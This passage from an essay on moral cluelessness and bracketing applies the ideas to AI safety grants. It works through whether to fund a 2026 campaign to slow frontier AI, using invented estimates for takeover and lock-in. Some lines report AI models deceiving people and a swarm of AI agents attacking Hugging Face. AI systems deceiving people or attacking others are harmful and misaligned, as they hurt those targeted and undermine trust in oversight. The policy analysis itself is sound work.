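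Clifton, who had rejected the bottom-up version in his own paper, called the essay's case very well argued and compelling, but wanted more discussion of people whose existence depends on the choice. The author replied with an example in which one option saves Mel from malaria but might also bring into existence Alice, who would suffer terribly. The reasons concerning Mel and Alice oppose each other, and it is unclear which is stronger. The author concluded that both options should be permissible, so a theory that gives no verdict is correct in this case. DiGiovanni agreed that a theory can give no verdict without being false, but said this weakens the essay's claim that it preserves guidance for altruists.

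They also disagreed about how much a bracketed verdict should count. Suppose an act saves a life and has an exactly even chance of doing enormous good or enormous harm later. Nobody thinks the even chance makes saving the life less urgent. The prize essay infers that unclear later effects shouldn't make it less urgent either. DiGiovanni still feels the verdict has less weight when the later effects are unclear than when they cancel out. He finds such a verdict much more compelling in private life, for example when he could spare someone he loves pointless pain and has no idea how this would affect the rest of their life.

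A participant in the competition's discussion challenged bracketing with the following case. An act gets you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and changes the chance of a dystopian lock-in in a direction you can't determine. Because the lock-in could make the injured person's life better or worse overall, you drop that person from the comparison. That leaves only your snack, so bracketing favors going ahead. The prize author replied that other moral reasons forbid leaving the glass. That is true, but the objection still stands, because anyone who set aside only the lock-in would compare a snack with a nasty injury and refuse. Dividing lives into shorter periods may help, since the injury would then count separately from whatever a lock-in does to the rest of the person's life.

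### What bracketing implies for AI safety

Under either version, if the funder can't tell whether AI safety work would affect lock-in for better or worse, she can't use that effect to justify the work. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes. They accept that some lock-ins may be clearly good or bad, but they doubt whether anyone can steer towards the good ones. They take several examples of efforts that could backfire from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. Warning people about catastrophic risks might show malicious people what to try.

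The argument doesn't rule out all AI projects. Kollin and colleagues concede that later effects are not always more obscure than earlier ones. The choice depends on whose welfare the funder can assess, and most victims of an AI catastrophe within the next ten years would be people alive today.

Reducing the risk of a catastrophe can be worth funding for the sake of people now alive, even if the funder gives no weight to future generations. At $4,500 per life saved, $1 million spent on bednets saves about 220 people. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, a $1 million grant that lowers its probability by 220 / 8,000,000,000, or about three millionths of a percentage point, saves as many in expectation.

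She would still need to know that the grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. DiGiovanni's illustrative range for the effect of control research on a rogue lock-in included both positive and negative values. If her own range for the grant's effect on a near-term catastrophe does too, she can't tell whether the grant is good for people alive today, and she has to leave them out of the comparison along with their descendants. The comparison then favors bednets, because she can still say who benefits from them.

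But the near-term question is easier because it depends mainly on the early links of her map, where she can get evidence. She also only has to ask how the people now living would fare, so she doesn't need to compare a human civilisation with an AI one over millions of years. A tyranny that began soon would harm them too, so she can't count every prevented takeover as a success. By this test, paying an independent team to check whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon looks more promising than general research that makes AI systems more obedient. The check has a fairly short path to a benefit for people alive today, while the obedience research has a longer path and better-known ways to backfire.

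Knowing that a grant's effect is clearly positive may not be enough for her to compare it with other causes. Suppose bednets are worth 2 units to the children who receive them, and a testing grant is worth between 1 and 4 units to everyone else alive now. The nets are better for the children, and the grant is better for everyone else. For both groups together, the grant is between 1 unit worse and 2 units better, so she can't rank the two under either version of bracketing. If she could raise the lower estimate from 1 to 2.5, the grant would rank higher under both. Bracketing therefore favours near-term benefits, but it doesn't always favour the cause with the most certain ones.

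If a lock-in might come soon, the clear benefit of bednets is also smaller, and AI work is more relevant to people alive today. A child saved from malaria might live another sixty years, but if the funder divides lives into periods and can't say anything about life after a lock-in in ten years' time, she can count only the first ten years.

### The wager on a best guess

Some critics think the funder can ignore this problem and follow her best guess. They argue that if the sceptics are wrong, she can use the guess to identify the option with the better total effect, and if they are right, she loses nothing by following it because no option is better than another in that respect. One participant in the competition's discussion concluded that cluelessness could never be relevant to a decision.

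An example from another competition essay shows when this sort of reasoning works. A box contains 100 balls, each red or blue, and someone who knows nothing else about the world has seen 99 of them, all red. If she favours simple patterns, she should be more than 99% confident that the last ball is red. If she gives every possible colouring of the 100 balls equal credence, her credence that the last ball is red stays at 50%. Suppose she can bet $1 on red at even odds. The bet is worth at least 98 cents under the first way of reasoning and nothing under the second, so she should take it even if she can't decide between them.

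The bet is safe because the second way of reasoning gives it a value of exactly zero. The funder's doubt gives her a range of values, and an indeterminate effect is not a zero effect. Suppose she is 50% confident that she may rely on the single estimate of +0.0058 from estimate 1a, 50% confident in the range from her constrained sign test, −0.0365 to +0.0365, and weights the two accordingly. The result runs from

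0.5 × 0.0058 − 0.5 × 0.0365 ≈ −0.015

to about +0.021, so her best guess hasn't settled the sign. She would have to be more than 86% confident in the single estimate before the whole range became positive. A person who already has that much confidence in exact estimates hardly needs the wager.

A defender can reply that this calculation handles the sceptical view wrongly. If two options are incomparable on a view, that view provides no objection to either, so the funder should set it aside and decide using the views that do favour an option. DiGiovanni himself develops this reply in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), where he applies top-down bracketing to moral and epistemic views instead of beneficiaries. On this approach, someone who gives some weight to a view on which the options are incomparable, and some to views that together favour the first option,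 should choose the first option.

This is a better argument than the simple wager, but it doesn't show that the funder should return to her original plan. Once she has left out the sceptical view, she still has to weigh the verdicts of the several other views she gives some weight to. A calculation with single probabilities may favour the research grant, ordinary bracketing may favour bednets, and a rule about promises may favour something else. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that weighing these verdicts would favour near-term causes. He also finds it hard to say whether a verdict from bracketing should outweigh one from a calculation with single probabilities, particularly if that calculation favours something bizarre.

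Someone who ignores the sceptical argument and follows her "best guess" might count only simple effects she can measure, or she might include every strange possibility she can think of. These two approaches can lead her to make opposite grants, and the wager doesn't determine which of them counts as carrying on as before.

She also has something to lose by following a guess. Suppose she guesses that exaggerating her researchers' results would attract more donors and do a little good overall. If the total effects of lying and telling the truth are incomparable, the guess gives her no real evidence that lying is better, and following it would still break her duty not to deceive people, which matters. The wager is more convincing when other reasons permit the options equally. Another competition essay defends even a coin toss in that case, if she has first used all the guidance she could reasonably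 get. That seems to justify choosing something, but it gives her no reason to think that the option she picks is better.

### Honesty, promises and risks to other people

DiGiovanni's argument leaves other moral reasons in place, such as avoiding dishonesty and acting with compassion, but these may also run into the problem of comparing total effects. A judge quoted in the discussion of *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* argues that, on any plausible moral view, you should save two drowning children instead of one if everything else is equal, so any such view needs at least a limited concern for consequences. Its defenders then have to explain how to apply that concern without bringing in all the remote effects that nobody can weigh.

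Honesty can still guide the choice fairly well. To decide whether a grant report is misleading, a funder has to know what the evidence is and how readers will understand the report, but she doesn't have to predict the next century. Honesty would require her to publish studies that found a safety method didn't work, and to tell her own donors that her estimates disagree about whether the grant does good. It would also forbid an engineer to call a system safe when the tests had not shown this. Long-run predictions become necessary again only for people who think a lie is permissible if it prevents a great enough disaster, because they have to judge which lies would do so.

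Promises are similar until they conflict with something else. A funder who has promised two years of support should make the second payment unless one of the triggers she agreed with the researchers has occurred. If Jane takes the job at the AI company, she may promise to keep its secrets and later learn that it is hiding a danger. Whether she should speak out depends partly on how many people the danger threatens. She can reasonably judge that from the foreseeable harm to people alive now, but if she has to include every long-run effect of the disclosure, she will again be trying to compare total effects that she cannot compare.

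The duty not to impose risks on others needs more qualification, and has to be limited to serious and foreseeable risks to people who haven't agreed to them. An absolute ban on raising anyone's chance of death would forbid driving, and even helping the old woman across the road, since the delay might put somebody in the path of a car. The limited duty clearly rules out leaving the broken glass. It also counts against paying researchers to build a dangerous AI system for an experiment if they can't contain it, however much the findings might help later generations.

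Whether it permits Jane's job depends on what "imposing a risk" means. If it means making harm more likely than it would otherwise have been, she still needs to know whether her work would speed AI up or slow it down, which she couldn't determine. If it means taking part in a project that endangers people without their consent, the answer is clearer, because she only needs to know what the company is doing and what she would contribute. But this meaning might also forbid her to join a team that makes the project less dangerous. A defender could distinguish building the system from testing it or limiting its use, and most people would probably see a moral difference between those jobs. That distinction would be hard to apply if her tests led the company to release products sooner.

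These duties rule out ways of acting more often than they select a cause. An honest research grant, an honest campaign and making no grant could all satisfy them. The general duty to help people favours doing something, but it is open to the judge's question about the drowning children. Bracketing could answer that question by explaining why the rescuer may count the children in front of her and leave out their unknown descendants. People who turn to ordinary morality to avoid the disputes about bracketing may therefore still need something like it.

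The funder's commitments may narrow the choice further. If donors gave her the money for AI safety, she has promised not to spend it on bednets, even if bracketing would favour them. She can still use bracketing to choose among AI safety projects, and prefer independent testing that should protect people in the next few years over research whose benefits depend on who controls the world afterwards. If she had raised the money for good causes in general, she could spend it on bednets, and would have to decide how much weight to give bracketing.

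## A worked case: campaigning to slow frontier AI development

One of the funder's first options was a campaign for stricter AI laws. This became a realistic option in 2026 because executives and staff at the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown. Suppose a campaign group asks her to help it win a slowdown of one or two years in the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The leading American companies would slow down together, and Chinese companies would join them if the two governments could agree.

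### What people proposed in 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments to prepare for a possible slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The difficulty behind the request, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

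In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought this was urgent because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

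Governments were less enthusiastic than the industry. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, while President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and that Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

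*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

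Others want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The new Democratic majority in Congress may make some law more likely, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump could veto it.

### How a slowdown could improve lock-in

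The main argument for a slowdown is that it gives people time to make AI systems safe. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. This is a good reason to think extra time is worth more now than in 2023, but the funder still doesn't know how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

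Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubts that a year or two is nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. On his view, a slowdown of one or two years could achieve a great deal if it led to a longer-lasting agreement, but little otherwise.

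A slowdown could also give institutions time to act. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This could matter as much for lock-in as the safety work, because legislatures could decide who may command powerful AI systems before anyone can seize power with them.

There is little evidence that institutions would use the time this way. The promise to admit independent evaluators is an early test, and the results are mixed. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

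### How a slowdown could make lock-in worse

The most common objection is that a slowdown would give the lead to an authoritarian government. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism, and that Chinese companies' models are not far behind in intelligence.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the US slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't copy American advances, for example by training their models on the outputs of American models. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new advances to copy, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that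 limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is the best evidence on the question, though it rests on rough estimates of how much Chinese companies gain by copying. It also applies only to a slowdown in which American companies keep improving their models. A complete two-year halt would be longer than even a 14-month lead.

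Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He argues that a small advantage in AI models need not bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. This objection is strong if AI improves gradually, but weaker if MacAskill is right that a small lead could soon become decisive during an intelligence explosion.

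The lead could also pass to less careful companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Google may have been just as careful, but its releases show that one company's delay doesn't force others to wait. A voluntary slowdown might have this problem, which a coordinated one would avoid.

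Companies might also keep buying chips during the slowdown and use them all at once when it ended. AI might then improve too suddenly for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that AI would probably advance more gradually if it arrived sooner, because less unused computing power would have built up.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone gives them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the companies' stock of chips doubled every year, they would have four times as many after two years, enough for about six and a half months of progress. The jump would then cancel about a quarter of the time gained. The jump could be much larger if companies used the extra chips to run AI systems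 that do AI research.

Finally, a slowdown could concentrate power in whoever enforces it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and he expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision to the companies and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

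Governments already have some of this power. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its models because of officials' concerns. The funder should therefore count only the power that a slowdown would add.

### The effect in numbers

Nobody has measured how a slowdown would affect lock-in, so all the probabilities and values below are invented. The funder can reduce her four attractor states to three outcomes. She values an AI takeover at 0, a broadly shared and reflective future at 1, and lock-in by a narrow human group at v. A v of 0.5 puts narrow lock-in halfway between the other two, a v of 0 makes it as bad as a takeover, and a v of −1 makes it much worse.

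Suppose the slowdown cuts the chance of a takeover by d percentage points and adds n points to the chance of narrow lock-in. The remaining d − n points go to the shared future, so the effect in points is

(d − n) × 1 + n × v − d × 0 = d − n(1 − v).

If d is 2, the slowdown breaks even at n = 4 when v is 0.5, at n = 2 when v is 0, and at n = 1 when v is −1. The table gives the break-even value of n for other values of d. The slowdown is good if n is below the break-even value and bad if n is above it.

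| Cut in the chance of takeover (d) | v = 0.5 | v = 0 | v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the slowdown makes a takeover more likely, perhaps because a less careful company gains the lead or because stockpiled chips cause a sudden jump. It can then do good only by making narrow lock-in less likely. That is possible if legislatures use the extra time to limit who can command AI systems, so the funder lets n run from −1 to 3. With d from −1 to 3 and v from −1 to 0.5, the worst and best effects are

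−1 − 3 × 2 = −7 and 3 + 1 × 2 = +5.

The sign of the effect is not robust. She also can't dismiss the worst case as an unlikely pairing of d and n, because a slowdown that only the more careful developers obeyed could make both takeover and tyranny more likely.

### What the campaign would bring about

The campaign can only change the chance that a slowdown happens. If it raises that chance by one in a thousand, its expected effect is a thousandth of the slowdown's effect, with the same sign. The funder has more reason to worry that the campaign will help bring about a different slowdown from the one campaigners ask for.

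Suppose v is 0. A coordinated slowdown has a d of 2 and an n of 1, so it is worth +1. A one-sided slowdown, which slows only some of the leading developers, has a d of 1 and an n of 3, so it is worth −2. The campaign does good only if more than two thirds of the slowdowns it causes are coordinated.

The law could also be too weak. Lifland's model predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day period, it predicts a delay of about four weeks if the company maintains the period throughout rapid progress. It predicts that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland is highly uncertain about the figures for the longer waiting period. Still, they suggest that the measures Amodei describes would fall well short of a one-year slowdown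 unless the agency lengthened the waiting period considerably.

Weakening a law could turn its net effect from good to bad. If a two-year delay cuts the chance of a takeover by 2 points, and the benefit is proportional to the delay, a four-month delay would cut it by about 0.3 points. But both laws might create the same powerful agency. If that agency adds 1 point to the chance of narrow lock-in and v is 0, the two-year slowdown is worth +1 and the four-month one about −0.7.

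### Which disagreements decide the sign

To see where research would help most, the funder can start with each input at the middle of its range (d = 1, n = 1 and v = −0.25) and then vary one at a time. The starting values give an effect of −0.25.

| Input she varies | Range | Effect across that range | What she could find out before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | −1 to 3 | +2.25 to −2.75 | Whether China would catch up, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and who would enforce the limits |
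| d | −1 to 3 | −2.25 to +1.75 | How much delay a law would buy and what safety teams would do with it |
| v | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to +0.5 | Very little |

Research could help with several of the disagreements about n. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If Chinese companies depend heavily on that data, they should fall further behind over the next year. If they don't fall further behind, either they have found other ways to copy or they depend less on copying than ChinaTalk says. If they depend less on copying, they would lose less from an American slowdown, which is a reason to raise n.

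The funder could also pay to test verification technology, which checks whether each side is keeping to the rules. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that this technology could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Engineers could test it by trying to hide a large training run from inspectors.

To estimate d, she could ask safety teams what they finished in the past year, what they would do with an extra year, and which results would lead their company to change or delay a model. A few months of interviews won't settle how hard it is to align an AI system much more capable than people, which is what Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about. But if the teams have no plans for the extra year, she should lower the top of her range for d.

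She is unlikely to learn v from any study, but she can make it matter less, because v affects the result only through n. If she could bring n close to zero, the effect would be close to d, whatever she thought about narrow lock-in.

### Redesigning the slowdown

She could offer the campaign money on condition that it asks for a law with these safeguards:

- **Divided control.** One body sets the limits, another inspects the companies, and courts can overrule both.
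- **No private advantage.** Officials can't use a model they are holding back to gain power for themselves, and companies can't keep unrestricted use of it either.
- **An expiry date.** The limits end unless a legislature renews them.
- **A gradual end.** The regulator raises the limits on computing power in steps, so that companies can't use all their stockpiled chips at once.
- **Conditions on rivals.** The strictest limits begin only when the main rivals accept them too.

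Amodei's proposal would divide control to some extent. He wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't block models through arbitrary or secret decisions, and he would let American states pass stricter laws. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls when the risks are so hard to measure, but he would still rather trust a government to make them than the companies. Dividing control fits both views, because officials could still stop a dangerous model but would have to defend their decision to someone else.

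The second safeguard matters most if the law relies on delaying model releases. ChinaTalk argues that release delays would preserve the US lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the delays would also leave a few companies with systems far more capable than anyone else's, which could increase n even if China fell further behind.

The last condition needs preparation on both sides. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, Lifland would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The funder's condition is more cautious about China, but it lets any rival block the strictest limits by refusing to join.

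If the safeguards lower the top of the range for n from 3 to 1, the effect runs from −3 to +5, so its sign is still not robust. With n at 1 and v at −1, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of a takeover by more than 2 points to do any good. The safeguards might also make the law harder to pass or slower to work. The midpoint of the effect's range stays positive only if they reduce d by less than 1 point.

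### What each rule recommends

The table compares each version of the campaign with making no grant.

| Rule | Original campaign (−7 to +5) | Redesigned campaign (−3 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Fund it or don't | Fund it or don't |
| Liberal rule | Fund it or don't | Fund it or don't |
| Maximin, applied to effects | Don't fund it | Don't fund it |
| Minimax regret | Don't fund it (largest regret 7, against 5 for no grant) | Fund it (3 against 5) |
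| Midpoint rule | Don't fund it (−1) | Fund it (+1) |
| Hurwicz rule | Fund it if the best outcome gets a weight above 0.58 | Fund it if the weight is above 0.375 |
| Robust satisficing | Passes only if she accepts a loss of 7 points | Passes if she accepts a loss of 3 points |
| Single probabilities, using the middle of each range | Don't fund it (−0.25) | Fund it (+1) |

The redesign reverses the verdicts of three decision rules, but whether the campaign's estimated effect is positive or negative still depends on which estimate is used. Maximality permits the same choices as before because the worst estimate is still below zero.

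If the funder brackets the far future instead, she has to count what a slowdown would cost people alive today. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose each year of delay means that AI fails to prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is six million. A two-year slowdown then costs 12 million lives. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people now alive, the slowdown saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of a takeover by more than

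12 million / 8 billion = 0.15 percentage points.

A d of 1 or 2 would easily be enough, but a d of −1 would make the slowdown harmful even without counting the delayed cures. Bracketing therefore favours the campaign only if she can show that a slowdown would make a near-term catastrophe less likely.

She could also wait for the verification tests. That would be sensible if the tests took a few months and Congress were still open to a law afterwards, but companies may automate much of their research in the meantime. She can instead pay half of the grant now, so the campaign can draft a law with the safeguards, and decide on the rest when the results arrive.

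### The decision record

The funder should write down her reasoning so that other people can challenge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that decision-makers also list what they don't understand, say whether it matters, and check that any simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. Barrett and colleagues found that they could apply their method to two scenarios, but they haven't yet shown that it measures how well a decision-maker understands the case.

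Her formula is the simplification that most needs that check. It is accurate enough if a slowdown mainly affects takeover and narrow lock-in, but not if it mainly makes a war between the United States and China more or less likely. Her review conditions could follow Sarma and colleagues, who advise tracking several imperfect indicators together, such as the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone and how much AI systems help with research.

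The record below assumes that she weighs missed benefits and harms equally and so chose minimax regret in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fund the redesigned campaign, with half the money now and half after the first review. Don't fund the original version. |
| Estimates (all invented) | The slowdown cuts the chance of takeover by −1 to 3 points (d). It adds −1 to 1 points to narrow lock-in with the safeguards, or −1 to 3 without them (n). Narrow lock-in is worth −1 to 0.5 (v). |
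| Effect if the slowdown happens | −3 to +5 points with the safeguards, −7 to +5 without them. The sign is not robust in either case. |
| Break-even values | If d is 2, n must be below 4 when v is 0.5, below 2 when v is 0, and below 1 when v is −1. If n is 1 and v is −1, d must be above 2. |
| Rule used | Minimax regret. The largest regret is 3 for funding the redesigned campaign and 5 for making no grant. |
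| Omissions that could change the sign | The chance of war. Whether a shared human future really is better than one run by AI systems. Any effect on how good each outcome is. Harm from a failed campaign, such as turning AI safety into a party dispute. Possibilities nobody has thought of. |
| Weakest evidence | That the safeguards would keep n at or below 1, and that safety teams would use the extra time well. |
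| Conditions for stopping the second payment | The bill loses its expiry date or its independent review. Some leading developers slow down while their main rivals refuse. Inspectors fail to find a hidden training run in a realistic test. |
| Conditions for an early review | Chinese models come within three months of American ones. AI systems automate more than half of AI research. The two governments reach or abandon an agreement on verification. |
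| Next review | In six months. Someone who opposes the campaign checks the estimates first. |
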